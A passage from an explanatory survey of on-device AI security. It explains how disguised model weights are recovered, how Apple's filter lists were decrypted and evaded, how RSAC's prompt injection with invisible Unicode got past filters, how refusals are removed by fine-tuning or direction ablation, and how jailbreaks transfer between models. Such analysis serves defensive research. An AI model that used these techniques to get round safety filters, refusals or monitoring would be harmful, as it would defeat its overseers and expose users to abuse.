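The attacker now knows the secret order, in which A came from P2, B from P3 and C from P1. A has length 10.09 and P2 has length 5, so the attacker undoes the rescaling by multiplying A by 5 / 10.09. This gives (0.10, 3.17, 3.86), which is within about 1% of the private column, (0.1, 3.2, 3.9). The result includes most of what the company's training changed, because the attacker used the public column only to identify A and estimate its original length. A little training on the model's own answers corrects the lengths further.

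With three weights per column, a wrong match can score as high as 0.65. Real columns have hundreds of weights, and unrelated columns of that size are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other, so the attack gets more reliable as models grow.

### How the disguises have fared

Wang and colleagues named this attack ArrowMatch and tried it on five disguises, using four models of up to 1.5 billion weights. It recovered at least 99.98% of the secret order. One test used BERT, an older language model, trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The stolen copy was right 91.7% of the time when TransLinkGuard protected the model, compared with 91.9% when nothing did and 55.3% for a black-box attacker. Earlier researchers had tested disguises by starting the attacker's training from the disguised weights, unchanged. That does worse than ignoring the exposed weights altogether, so it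 made weak disguises look strong.

One of the five, TSQP, trains the private model's weights to point away from those of the public model it was built from. It resisted attack slightly better than the others, but moving the weights further from the public model's lowers accuracy, because the private model gets most of its ability from the public one.

Wang and colleagues then proposed their own disguise, ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions. The enclave makes up one secret column v and adds a different multiple of it to each private column before shuffling. To remove the mask, the enclave multiplies the incoming data by v once, which takes little compute. A stolen copy had only 1.10 times the black-box accuracy. GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, took 6.4 seconds, compared with 23.3 seconds when the whole model ran in the enclave and 4.3 seconds for a split that leaves the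 weights undisguised.

They also argued that undoing ArrowCloak amounts to Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that this argument runs in the wrong direction. Proving that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as Learning with Errors requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Rewriting ArrowCloak to resemble Learning with Errors shows at most that someone who could solve Learning with Errors could break ArrowCloak, and there might still be an easier way to break it.

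Every column in a table has some multiple of the same v added to it, so the exposed columns vary far more along that direction than along any other. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds this direction. The attacker then removes the part of every column, public and exposed, that lies along v. Each column loses only one dimension out of hundreds, so the matching works again. This attack needed no answers from the model. It recovered at least 99.92% of the order, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

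Using many secret columns instead of one weakens the attack. With 512 of them in the BERT review classifier, the attacker still recovered 99.98% of the order, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about chance level for a two-way question. But removing 512 secret columns from a 768 × 768 table takes the enclave about 786,000 multiplications per token (2 × 512 × 768), more than the 589,824 it would need to run the layer without a GPU.

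Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why this line of work keeps failing. They show that however a designer combines shuffling, rescaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks, the result simplifies to

W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

where W is the private table, S changes a few entries, L is a low-rank mask, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. Two shuffles in a row are just another shuffle, for example, and two low-rank masks add up to one of slightly higher rank. Stacking more of the same tricks therefore brings no new kind of protection.

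The Collapse attack also exploits a precaution in several designs, which periodically replace the secret numbers so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long. Each replacement gives the device's owner another view of the same weights, and Collapse needs only four views. Suppose the attacker picks 32 columns from each of two views, and each view has a mask of rank 2. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, together they span only 36 independent directions (32 + 2 + 2). Unrelated sets would span up to 64. By swapping columns and recounting the directions, the attacker can line up the views, then isolate the masks and subtract them. The attacker uses the public model only at the end, to put the columns in their original order and help recover their lengths.

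Collapse succeeded against ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. Xiong and colleagues had reported that a thief facing LoRO got only 0.94 times the black-box accuracy, and that answers took 1.49 times as long as the baseline, compared with 112 times for a fully enclosed model. Zhou and colleagues propose two additional tricks that mix columns and disturb rows, which reduced Collapse to the black-box level on average. They tested the new disguise only against the existing version of Collapse and do not claim that it is secure in general. Their caution is wise, since ShadowNet, ArrowCloak and LoRO all looked safe in their designers' own tests.

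A slower kind of disguise may be more secure. GroupCover mixes groups of columns, which changes their directions, but the enclave has to do a sizeable fraction of the original multiplication to undo the mixing. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff across the field in *SLIM*: schemes with security guarantees are slow because they call the enclave so often, and the fast ones are insecure.

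### When a public base model gives the secret away

The attacks on partitions work best when a company fine-tunes a public model and lets the changed weights leave the enclave, either in plain form or disguised by a method that takes little compute. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has the exact version of the public model that the company started from. A model that only shares its structure would probably be useless for matching, because its columns come from a different training run. If Google split Gemini Nano 4 in this way, an attacker would naturally start with its base model, Gemma 4. Apple publishes no such base for its on-device models.

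The evidence also comes mostly from light fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained their language models for only three passes over the data. A company that retrained a public model for months might move the directions further, though the experience with TSQP suggests it can't move them very far without losing the benefit of starting from the public model.

If a company trains its model from scratch, the attacker has no original to compare it with. Wang and colleagues think the simple disguises may then be good enough, but they did not test this. Relying on this would be unwise if the disguise changes regularly, because the early steps of Collapse remove the low-rank masks without any public model. The attacker would then have the private columns in an unknown order and at unknown lengths, and nobody seems to have shown whether that is enough to rebuild a working model. Hiding a few layers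 and leaving the rest in plain form is weaker still. For example, an attacker who has every layer except the last can keep them all and train a new last layer, even without a public model.

A public base model does no harm if nothing private leaves the enclave, as in TEESlice. An adapter is the obvious way to do this for language models. The GPU can multiply the data by the public table while the enclave multiplies it by the adapter and adds the two results. With an adapter like the one in the first section's LoRA example, the enclave does one sixty-fourth as much multiplication as the GPU. Zhang and colleagues suggested this combination but did not build it.

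The company must not merge the adapter into the base weights, though, as developers often do to make the model run faster. When Wang and colleagues trained models with LoRA and then disguised the resulting weights, ArrowMatch worked as well as it had against full fine-tuning.

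## Filters and refusals on a machine the user controls

Vendors use encryption, enclaves and partitions to hide a model's weights. They also use several safeguards in different parts of the software to control what the model writes.

A system prompt is text that the software places before the user's request to tell the model what its job is and what to avoid. Apple calls the version that app developers write "instructions". Training teaches the model to give this text priority over the user's, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The other two safeguards are refusal training, whose effects are stored in the weights, and filters, which run outside the model and can block a prompt or a reply whatever the model does.

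| Safeguard | Who can change it on a hosted service | Who can change it on a device |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider, and developers for their own apps | The vendor, app developers, and owners who call the model with their own instructions |
| Refusal training | The provider | The vendor, and anyone with the weights and code that can train them |
| Filters | The provider, and developers where it allows them | The vendor, developers within its limits, and owners who control the surrounding software |

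Copying a model's weights does not copy the filters that an application runs separately. In 2024, people ran Gemini Nano in MediaPipe, outside Chrome and without any checks that Chrome applied. The effects of any refusal training Google had given the model remained, because they are stored in the weights.

When a filter blocks a request on Apple's systems, the app receives an error called guardrailViolation. When the model refuses, it usually writes an apology that looks like any other reply. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that an app can catch a refusal as an error only in guided generation, where the model fills in a structure that the app defines. With free text, the app can't always tell a refusal from a summary.

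Both safeguards also block harmless requests. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive*, a developer testing an early 2025 beta found that Apple's model wouldn't name the capitals of real countries but would name those of the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that real countries had set off a filter against politics. By the fourth beta the model answered these questions, though the filter still blocked a journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. Apple offers developers a more permissive filter setting, but only for plain-text replies, according to *Safety and Best Practices*.

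Refusals are harder for a developer to work around. In 2026, developers testing iOS 27 reported in a thread titled *Foundation Models* that Apple's new model refused health questions more often than its predecessor. The maker of a journaling app had run the same code on iOS 26 without trouble. Because the tendency to refuse is in the model's weights, developers can't switch it off. They have to reword their prompts or wait for Apple to retrain the model.

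### The prompts Apple left in plain text

In August 2024 a Reddit user called devanxd2000 found what looked like the prompts for Apple's AI features in the system files of macOS 15.1 Beta 1, the first public test of those features. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, quotes two of them. One instructs the model to improve a draft email in no more than 50 words and includes the sentence "Do not hallucinate." The other instructs a model to label each request for a picture "Safe" or "Unsafe" and to list which of twelve categories an unsafe request falls into, such as drugs, gore, self-harm or weapons.

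The picture prompt shows that these safeguards can overlap, because its filter is a language model following a system prompt. As with any other language model, a user could mislead it, in this case into answering "Safe", by writing a request that looks like a further instruction. Willison expected people to find this easy.

The files alone don't prove that Apple's features worked this way. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* cautions that the files might have been left over from development. Someone could have tested this by editing a prompt and checking whether the output changed. macOS protects its system folders, which makes editing them awkward, but the Mac's owner can turn that protection off.

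Reading a company's prompt does much less damage than copying its model, but some companies treat their prompts as trade secrets. Users of a hosted service have to get the model to reveal its prompt, and they often fail. With an on-device model, the prompt has to be in the app or the operating system, where a patient device owner can find it without querying the model.

### The encrypted rules of 2025

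In mid-2025 a developer using the name BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of the safety rules that accompany Apple's models. According to SourcePulse's summary of the project, *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, the developer attached Apple's debugger, LLDB, to the macOS process that applies the rules and extracted the encryption key. One script then decrypted the files, and another removed duplicates and sorted the rules by region and language. The published set dates from 28 June 2025.

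Like the Android apps that Sun and colleagues opened, a program that uses an encrypted file has to obtain the key. macOS normally stops debuggers from attaching to Apple's own processes, but a Mac's owner can turn off this protection too. Apple seems to have protected these rules less carefully than it protects other developers' models, whose key Pastuszak could not recover.

The files contain separate lists for separate features, such as suggested email replies, notification summaries and help with writing code. Some rules reject any text containing an exact phrase, some delete a phrase, and others reject text that matches a pattern. The pattern for Boris Johnson, for example, ignores capitalization and allows extra spaces between the names. A few rules only correct the capitalization of Apple's product names.

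Publication of the rules let people check things that a hosted provider would normally keep private, such as whether the rules were in use. One list, for text summaries in Apple's Writing Tools, contained only the name of an old racist caricature and "granular mango serpent", an unlikely phrase probably included for testing. A reader who put these into a document got an error instead of a summary, while documents about death were still summarized. A longer list of words about death seems to apply to summaries that the phone produces automatically, where Apple may have wanted to avoid announcing a death in a cheerful one-line notification.

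They could also check the lists for political bias. The lists include politicians from rival parties, such as Keir Starmer and Rishi Sunak in Britain and Cyril Ramaphosa and John Steenhuisen in South Africa. This looks more like an attempt to avoid politics than support for one side. Such lists are hard to keep up to date because new politicians keep becoming prominent.

Some rules were poor. A version of the list for China misspelled the name of New Zealand's former prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, as "Jacinda Arden", so the pattern would miss the correct spelling. Readers noticed that the patterns about death would also catch innocent phrases such as "pass on". In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the site Tildes, one reader found that the Danish list for email replies was a translation of the American one, including its phrases about black Americans and illegal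 immigrants, though Denmark has its own prejudices. The reader concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in America, but a small team translating one list into every language would produce the same result.

These lists are only part of Apple's filtering. BlueFalconHD believed they ran before a separate safety model, so a phrase missing from the lists could still be blocked. But reading the lists makes evasion easier. Someone who knows the exact pattern can see that "B0ris Johnson", with a zero, gets past it, and a language model will still understand the name. Users of a hosted service would have to work out the list by trial and error.

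A user who can read the rules may not be able to replace them. SourcePulse describes tools for extracting and decrypting the files, but none for making a Mac accept an edited version.

### An attack that left the filters running

RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, showed in 2026 that an attacker didn't need to tamper with the filters. Its paper *Rotten Apples* considers an iPhone app that uses Apple's model to process emails, web pages or PDF files. The attacker, the outsider from the first section, controls part of that material but has no access to the phone. They try to make the app display text that Apple's safeguards would normally block, such as a phishing message. The victim is the device's owner.

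The researchers had to make the model ignore the app's instructions and get harmful text past the model's own refusals and Apple's two filters. To override the app's instructions, they used a kind of prompt injection called a Neural Exec, a string that looks like gibberish to people but makes a model follow the words inside it as instructions. An automated search produces the string, which the attacker can reuse with different instructions and hide inside ordinary text.

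RSAC's researchers got past Apple's filters by making the stored text differ from the text on screen. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters that control how text is displayed. The researchers used these so that the filters checked harmless-looking text while the user saw something offensive. Security researchers have known about this class of weakness for years, and RSAC's team was surprised that it worked here. The technique usually got past the model's own refusals too.

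For each trial, the researchers randomly picked an app's instructions, a harmful sentence and a Wikipedia paragraph, and combined them with the attack in one prompt. They sent 100 such prompts to the model through the operating system, and the attack succeeded on 76. With so few trials, the true success rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be between about 67% and 83%.

In the 100 trials, an attack counted as a success if the model produced a sentence the researchers had written, often an insult. This is alarming if the sentence appears inside an app that the user trusts, but it doesn't show that the model would give an attacker dangerous information they didn't already have. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket* adds that an attacker might reach any data the app can use, such as fitness records or family videos, but the trials did not test this.

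RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using vulnerable apps. The estimate is very rough because it starts from the number of App Store reviews and assumes that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one. RSAC had seen no sign of real attacks, and Apple strengthened its defences in a system update before the results came out.

The researchers did not need to extract the model for this attack, because they used it through Apple's official interface. As far as RSAC could tell, apps and users cannot read the weights on the device, and RSAC knew of no way to prompt the model without passing through the filters. The same weakness could affect a hosted model that reads untrusted web pages. The local model, however, let the researchers practise without anyone watching, as the next section discusses. RSAC doesn't explain which model's weights, if any, it used to search for the string.

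### Why an earlier test found Apple's model safe

*A First Look*, by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, reached a much more favourable verdict in June 2025. CyCraft tested Apple's model in the first beta of macOS 26 on a MacBook Pro, using three collections of prompts that other researchers had published, and compared it with other models of roughly similar size.

| Test | Prompts | Apple's score | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4.1-nano |
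|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (tricks to obtain forbidden content) | 2,280 | 99.5% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Prompt injection (user text that overrides the system prompt) | 196 | 70.4% | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Prompt extraction (attempts to reveal the system prompt) | 300 | 75.9% | 44.1% | 51.7% |

The jailbreak score is the average of grades that another language model gave each reply, from 0 (the model gave in) to 1 (it resisted). CyCraft gave full marks whenever Apple's filter returned an error, and the filter blocked most of the jailbreak prompts. The comparison therefore somewhat favors Apple's model, since people usually run open models such as Llama without a filter.

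Apple's prompt-injection result was not very strong. About 58 of the 196 attempts worked, and Apple's model resisted only about two more than GPT-4.1-nano. Apple recommends writing important rules in capitals, and CyCraft found that this raised the share of attempts resisted to 76.0%. That is a gain of 11 prompts, small enough that chance might explain much of it.

The main difference between the tests is that CyCraft's main prompts were fixed and public, while RSAC designed its attack to defeat this kind of system. A vendor can train its filter on well-known jailbreaks, so a fixed set shows more about how a system handles casual users than determined attackers. CyCraft also looked for obviously harmful replies, which a filter can recognise, whereas RSAC's method disguised the text. The tests used different versions of Apple's software, which could account for part of the gap.

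CyCraft's own second test supports the same conclusion. It started with 50 harmful requests, and another language model repeatedly rewrote each one based on the answers it got. Many of the requests ended up looking like academic research or simulations. CyCraft judged that 13 of the 50 produced technical detail that might help an attacker, including a plan for breaking into a network, and that another five were borderline. CyCraft counts these as edge cases, but about one in four is a lot for a test of only 50 runs. A person has to decide what counts as useful detail, so another reviewer might get a different number.

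Theory also gives a reason to expect determined attackers to win. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026) shows that, under common cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof doesn't establish that Apple's model is one of them. But a filter on a phone has to run quickly alongside the model, and RSAC's attack worked because the model could interpret text that the filters misread.

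### Removing refusals from the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can undo its refusal training without clever prompts, because that training adjusted the weights and the attacker can adjust them again. The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. This usually means training a small LoRA adapter, which a single graphics card can handle for a model of this size.

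Fine-tuning on very few examples may be enough to remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, largely undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so hosting alone doesn't prevent this. But a provider can inspect the examples, reject them and close the account, which it can't do when users train a model on their own computers.

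Apple lets developers train adapters for its on-device model, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes. A developer could presumably weaken the model's refusals this way, by accident or on purpose. The filters would still check prompts and replies, so it makes sense to have both safeguards.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a way to remove refusals without training. Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next as a model works. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation, then

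x′ = x − (x · r) r

removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest alone. With two numbers instead of thousands, suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10). Then x · r = 11, and x′ = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r. The attack on ArrowCloak in the previous section used the same subtraction to remove a secret mask.

Applying the subtraction to the weights that produce the activations makes the change permanent. In tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, the altered models mostly stopped refusing and lost little ability. Hobbyists soon published many models altered in this way.

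Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety*, asked how few weights an attacker would have to change to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They scored each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signal it usually receives. They calculated one set of scores while the model refused 420 harmful requests and another while it answered ordinary ones. They set to zero the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers, then tested the model on 100 new harmful requests.

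| Weights set to zero | Share of the model | Replies with no refusal phrase | Score on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Not reported | 52.2% |
| Selected weights in one part of the attention step | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |
| Selected weights in one part of the feed-forward step | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| Selected weights throughout the model | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |

Changing 0.19% of the model's weights let 53 of the 100 requests through, with very little loss of ability. The study counted a request as successful if the reply lacked the usual refusal phrases, so some of the 53 replies may have been useless. It did not report how often the unmodified model passed the same test, so the increase can't be calculated. It also did not compare its choice of weights with a random one. The model is old, and newer models may spread their refusals differently across their weights.

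The study concerns hardware-fault attacks, which corrupt a victim's model by flipping individual bits in memory. It only simulated the effect by editing the weights, and 0.19% of 7 billion weights is about 13 million, far too many for an attack of that kind. The owner of a device has no reason to limit the number of changes, so the findings matter more for an intruder who can write to the model's file on someone else's machine. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, an altered weight affects every later request, including steps that an automated assistant takes without showing the user. AttestLLM, the checking system described earlier, is designed to catch such edits.

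How much an attacker gains depends on the model. Nobody appears to have shown any of these methods working on Apple's own model. Anyone can retrain Aion Instruct, whose weights are public, but they could instead download an open model that someone else has already altered, and would probably choose a larger, more capable one.

Filtering material out of the training data is harder to undo than refusal training. Removing refusals only exposes what the model has already learned, so an attacker who wants dangerous knowledge the model never acquired has to find and supply it. Apple (2025) filters profanity and unsafe material out of its training data.

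### Image generators

Image models give the clearest example of a filter failing on the user's machine. In August 2022 Stability AI, a British company, released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model that could run on an ordinary gaming PC. Such models have no refusal training, since they produce a picture from whatever text they receive. The company's safeguard was a separate program called the safety checker.

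The checker converted each finished picture into a list of numbers and measured its cosine similarity to stored lists that represented forbidden concepts. If any similarity exceeded a set threshold, the software replaced the picture with a black one. The check ran on the user's computer in open-source code. Users deleted it or switched it off with a setting, and popular programs for running the model left it out.

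Stability AI had published the forbidden concepts only as numbers, not as words. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words by converting many candidate words to numbers and looking for matches. They found that the checker covered sexual content but ignored violence and gore. People who had the hidden list on their own computers could work out its contents, as they could with Apple's rules three years later.

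Stability AI then tried filtering the training data. Version 2.0, released that November, was trained on far fewer nude images. Users complained that it had become worse at drawing people, and the company loosened the filter in version 2.1 two weeks later. Many users kept the older version, which the company could not take back, or trained the new one on the missing material.

Large vendors have since moved some of the checking back to their servers. When Microsoft launched the image generator in Paint for Copilot+ PCs in 2024, the PC made the picture, but users had to sign in and stay online so that Microsoft's cloud service could screen for harmful content. iPhone owners can't alter the filters for Apple's Image Playground either, now that its model runs on servers. In apps that run Stable Diffusion locally, the developer decides what to check, and a user who dislikes the choice can install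 a different app.

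## Queries that no server counts or records

Microsoft required people to sign in before Paint would make a picture. This gave it a filter that users couldn't edit, and also let it see which account asked for each picture and how often. The maker of an image program that runs entirely on the user's machine doesn't learn who asks for pictures or how often.

### What a provider can do with a record

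A hosted provider has to tie each request to an account or an API key, a secret string that a program sends to identify the paying customer, in order to cap queries and ban accounts. The provider can also revoke a key, which cuts off every program that uses it, including malware already running on other people's computers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a case of this in November 2025. A group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to help attack about thirty organisations. The operators split the work into small pieces that looked harmless on their own, so a filter that checked one prompt at a time would have had little reason to block them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, and warned the affected organisations. By then the group had already broken into a few of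 its targets, so Anthropic's records limited the damage but did not prevent it.

### How detection limits trial and error

A simple model shows what the record is worth against an attacker who works by trial and error. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The provider detects each attempt with probability d, whether or not it succeeds, and closes the account at once. The attacker wins on a given attempt if every earlier one failed unnoticed, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d) each time, and this one succeeds unnoticed, which has probability p(1 − d). Adding up the chances of winning on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

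P = p(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If one attempt in a thousand works and the provider catches one in a hundred, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account (0.00099 / 0.01099). If no one monitors the attempts, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually.

| Chance of detection per attempt | Chance of an undetected success, when p = 0.001 | Average attempts before success or detection |
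|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 909 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 10 |

When both probabilities are small, P is close to p / (p + d), so their ratio matters more than the size of either. A provider that catches only 1% of attempts can still be effective against a trick that rarely works.

An unwatched attacker can also work quickly. Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, timed Gemini Nano in Chrome at about 1.4 seconds a prompt on a laptop with a graphics card. At that speed, the laptop can process about 61,700 prompts a day, and the thousand attempts in the first row of the table take 23 minutes. Even an attack that works once in 100,000 attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding within a day. On the ordinary processor, a prompt took 3.7 seconds, which still allows more than 23,000 a day.

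These values of p and d are illustrative, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. An attacker learns from failures, so p tends to rise. A provider that reads an account's history gains evidence from each odd request, so d tends to rise too. But a detector that misses one version of a trick will probably miss the next, so a hundred attempts can give the provider far fewer than a hundred independent chances to notice.

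The formula also leaves out attackers who continue from another account after a ban. An attacker with ten accounts, each with a 9% chance of success, has about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Bans therefore work best when accounts are hard to replace, for example because the provider requires a payment card or proof of identity.

Unlimited attempts also help an attacker only if success is worth something. Getting a small local model to write an insult gains the attacker very little. Shipped models used as safeguards, such as the scam and selfie checks described earlier, are better targets.

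### Chrome's phishing detector

Chrome has long included a classifier that looks for phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords. In 2016 Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, took it apart. It consisted of 2,130 rules, each with a weight and most with between one and four features, such as a word on the page or a web address made of numbers. Chrome multiplied each rule's weight by how strongly the page matched it, added the results to get a total L, and converted that into a score between 0 and 1:

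score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

A score of 0.5 or more marked the page as suspicious. One real rule had a weight of about −1.27 because its features were typical of honest pages. A phishing page with a total of 1 would score 0.73. If the phisher added that rule's features in full, the total would fall to −0.27 and the score to 0.43, so Chrome would let the page through.

Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their hashes. The researchers hashed large collections of words and other candidates and looked for matches, which recovered 815 of the 1,009 features in about a dozen hours. This let them fully reconstruct 1,807 of the rules (84.8%). They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the detector.

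Google had a second check on its servers, but Chrome sent a page's address there only if the page's local score was at least 0.5. A phisher who kept the score below that level therefore avoided both the warning and the server check.

Google later added a classifier that judges a small screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues extracted it in 2023 for *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. The 3 MB file was in TensorFlow Lite format, which doesn't support calculating gradients, so they rebuilt the network in ordinary TensorFlow. On 20 test pages, the rebuilt version gave nearly the same results. They then used gradients to alter 135 phishing pages that the classifier had caught, and all 135 evaded it while still looking convincing. The people who copied Gemini Nano in 2024 got stuck at the equivalent rebuilding step, but they were working with a language model that had billions of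 weights and a structure they didn't know.

The 2016 tricks still worked on the older classifier seven years later. Miao and colleagues found that two lightweight defences let the image classifier catch most of the altered pages again, but a phisher could extract the strengthened model and repeat the attack. Neither study tested Gemini Nano, which Chrome now also uses to detect scams.

### Apple's NeuralHash

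In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos people upload to iCloud. Each phone would compute a fingerprint of every photo with a network called NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted list. The network has 1.8 million weights and turns a picture into 128 numbers. The software then checks which side of 96 fixed planes those numbers fall on and records one bit for each plane. Resizing or cropping a picture should leave most of the 96 bits unchanged.

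Apple's NeuralHash network was already in its operating systems. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted the network from iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python. Within 48 hours of its publication, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's devices, anonymous users had made several pictures that shared a fingerprint with an unrelated picture.

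Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how easily an image could be altered to match a fingerprint on the secret list. As a stand-in for that list, they used the fingerprints of 20,580 dog photos. For each of 10,000 other images, they found the closest fingerprint on the list and used gradients to adjust the pixels so that the image's fingerprint would match it. They succeeded for 90.8% of the images, in about 1,200 steps on average, and the changes were often hard to see. Matching one particular fingerprint would probably be harder than matching the nearest of 20,580.

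Apple answered that the extracted version was not the final one. Its design also included checks on its servers. Apple (2021) describes a threshold, initially 30 matches, below which the servers could not read any of an account's match results. Above the threshold, the servers would check the matching pictures with a second, independent fingerprint, and a person would review them before Apple closed the account. Apple kept the second fingerprint only on its servers, so nobody could practise against it.

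These server checks were better at protecting innocent people from false matches than at catching guilty people. Someone who altered an illegal picture until its fingerprint no longer matched would never trigger them. A post on the blog Educated Guesswork called the first collision unsurprising and said it changed little about the system. That seems right for false accusations, given the human review, but people could test evasion on a home computer, which was a real weakness.

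Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism, much of it about privacy, but NeuralHash remains on its devices for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel showed that an attacker needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the design to find different images with the same fingerprint. They ran NeuralHash on unaltered photos of celebrities' faces and found several visibly different pairs with identical fingerprints after about 65,000 evaluations. If the 96-bit fingerprints were random, they would have expected to need about 280 trillion. Apple reproduced the results.

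A limit on uploads might not have stopped that run, since some people's photo libraries are as large. But a server would not have returned the fingerprints, so the researchers would have had nothing to compare. The images in each of their pairs match each other, not an entry on Apple's list, so the pairs do not show how often the system would have flagged someone.

### Whether practice on a local model helps against a hosted one

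An attacker could search for working prompts on a local model and send only the finished ones to a hosted model. The provider would then receive a handful of requests instead of thousands. By the formula above, if 2% of these prompts work on the hosted model and the provider still detects 1% of requests, the attacker has a 66% chance of succeeding undetected, compared with 9% when one attempt in a thousand worked.

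*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains why unrecorded queries worry security researchers. A universal jailbreak is text that defeats a model's refusals whatever harmful question it accompanies. When the paper was published, nobody had a method of producing one for a large hosted model by querying only that model, so openly available models offered attackers another route.

The evidence on how well such prompts transfer is mixed. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) reported in November that prompts tuned on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that a powerful PC can run, worked against hosted models 17.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 47.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time. Some of that success may come from the prompts' wording rather than the tuning, since prompts from the same collection worked on the local model 18.3% of the time before any tuning.

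Attacks that embed an optimised string of odd characters work much less often. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings optimised on Qwen3-4B, which is about the size of the models that browsers ship. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and roughly 25% to 36% on larger models from the same Qwen family.

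However, a jailbreak made for one model doesn't necessarily work on another in the same family. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes attacks evolved separately against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The attacks produced harmful replies 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were made for, and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers an explanation. Among 20 open models, pairs that represented the same prompts internally in similar ways were consistently vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Two generations of one family may represent prompts considerably differently if the company changes how it trains them.

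The strength of the practice model also matters, because someone who practises only on a weak model may learn attacks that fail on a strong one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to mislead AI agents with hidden instructions. None of the attacks that succeeded against an open Qwen model worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

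All of these hosted models date from 2025, and none of the studies started from Gemini Nano or Apple's on-device model. The studies suggest that prompts developed on a small local model transfer poorly to unrelated hosted models and better to its close relatives. Even a low rate of transfer is useful to someone with many prompts to try, unless the provider's filters detect the strange text.

An attack developed on one copy of a model does not need to transfer to a different model when the target runs the same one. The phisher's victims use the classifier that the phisher has already tested, and RSAC's researchers tuned their attack on Apple's system, unobserved by any provider, before it could reach anyone else's phone. Local practice is therefore most dangerous to other users of the same model, unless an update has changed their copies.

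### An intruder who uses the victim's model

Someone who breaks into a computer can also use the model on it. Security specialists call using software already on the machine "living off the land." Intruders do this because a trusted program attracts less attention than a new one. Fleshman and Lucas, of the Army Cyber Institute and Nvidia, tested Gemini Nano for this purpose. They assumed the intruder could already run programs as an ordinary user, for example after a successful phishing message, and gave the model a short control script.

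They first tested whether the model could search files for secrets, as an intruder might want it to. In a set of 500 source-code files, which included decoys that looked like secrets, it found 93% of the files that contained a password or similar secret, but only 65% of the files it flagged contained one. When ordinary code files replaced the decoys, that 65% rose to 90%. The model also recognised 98% of the pictures in a simple image test and chose correctly in 86% of tests of its ability to call software functions.

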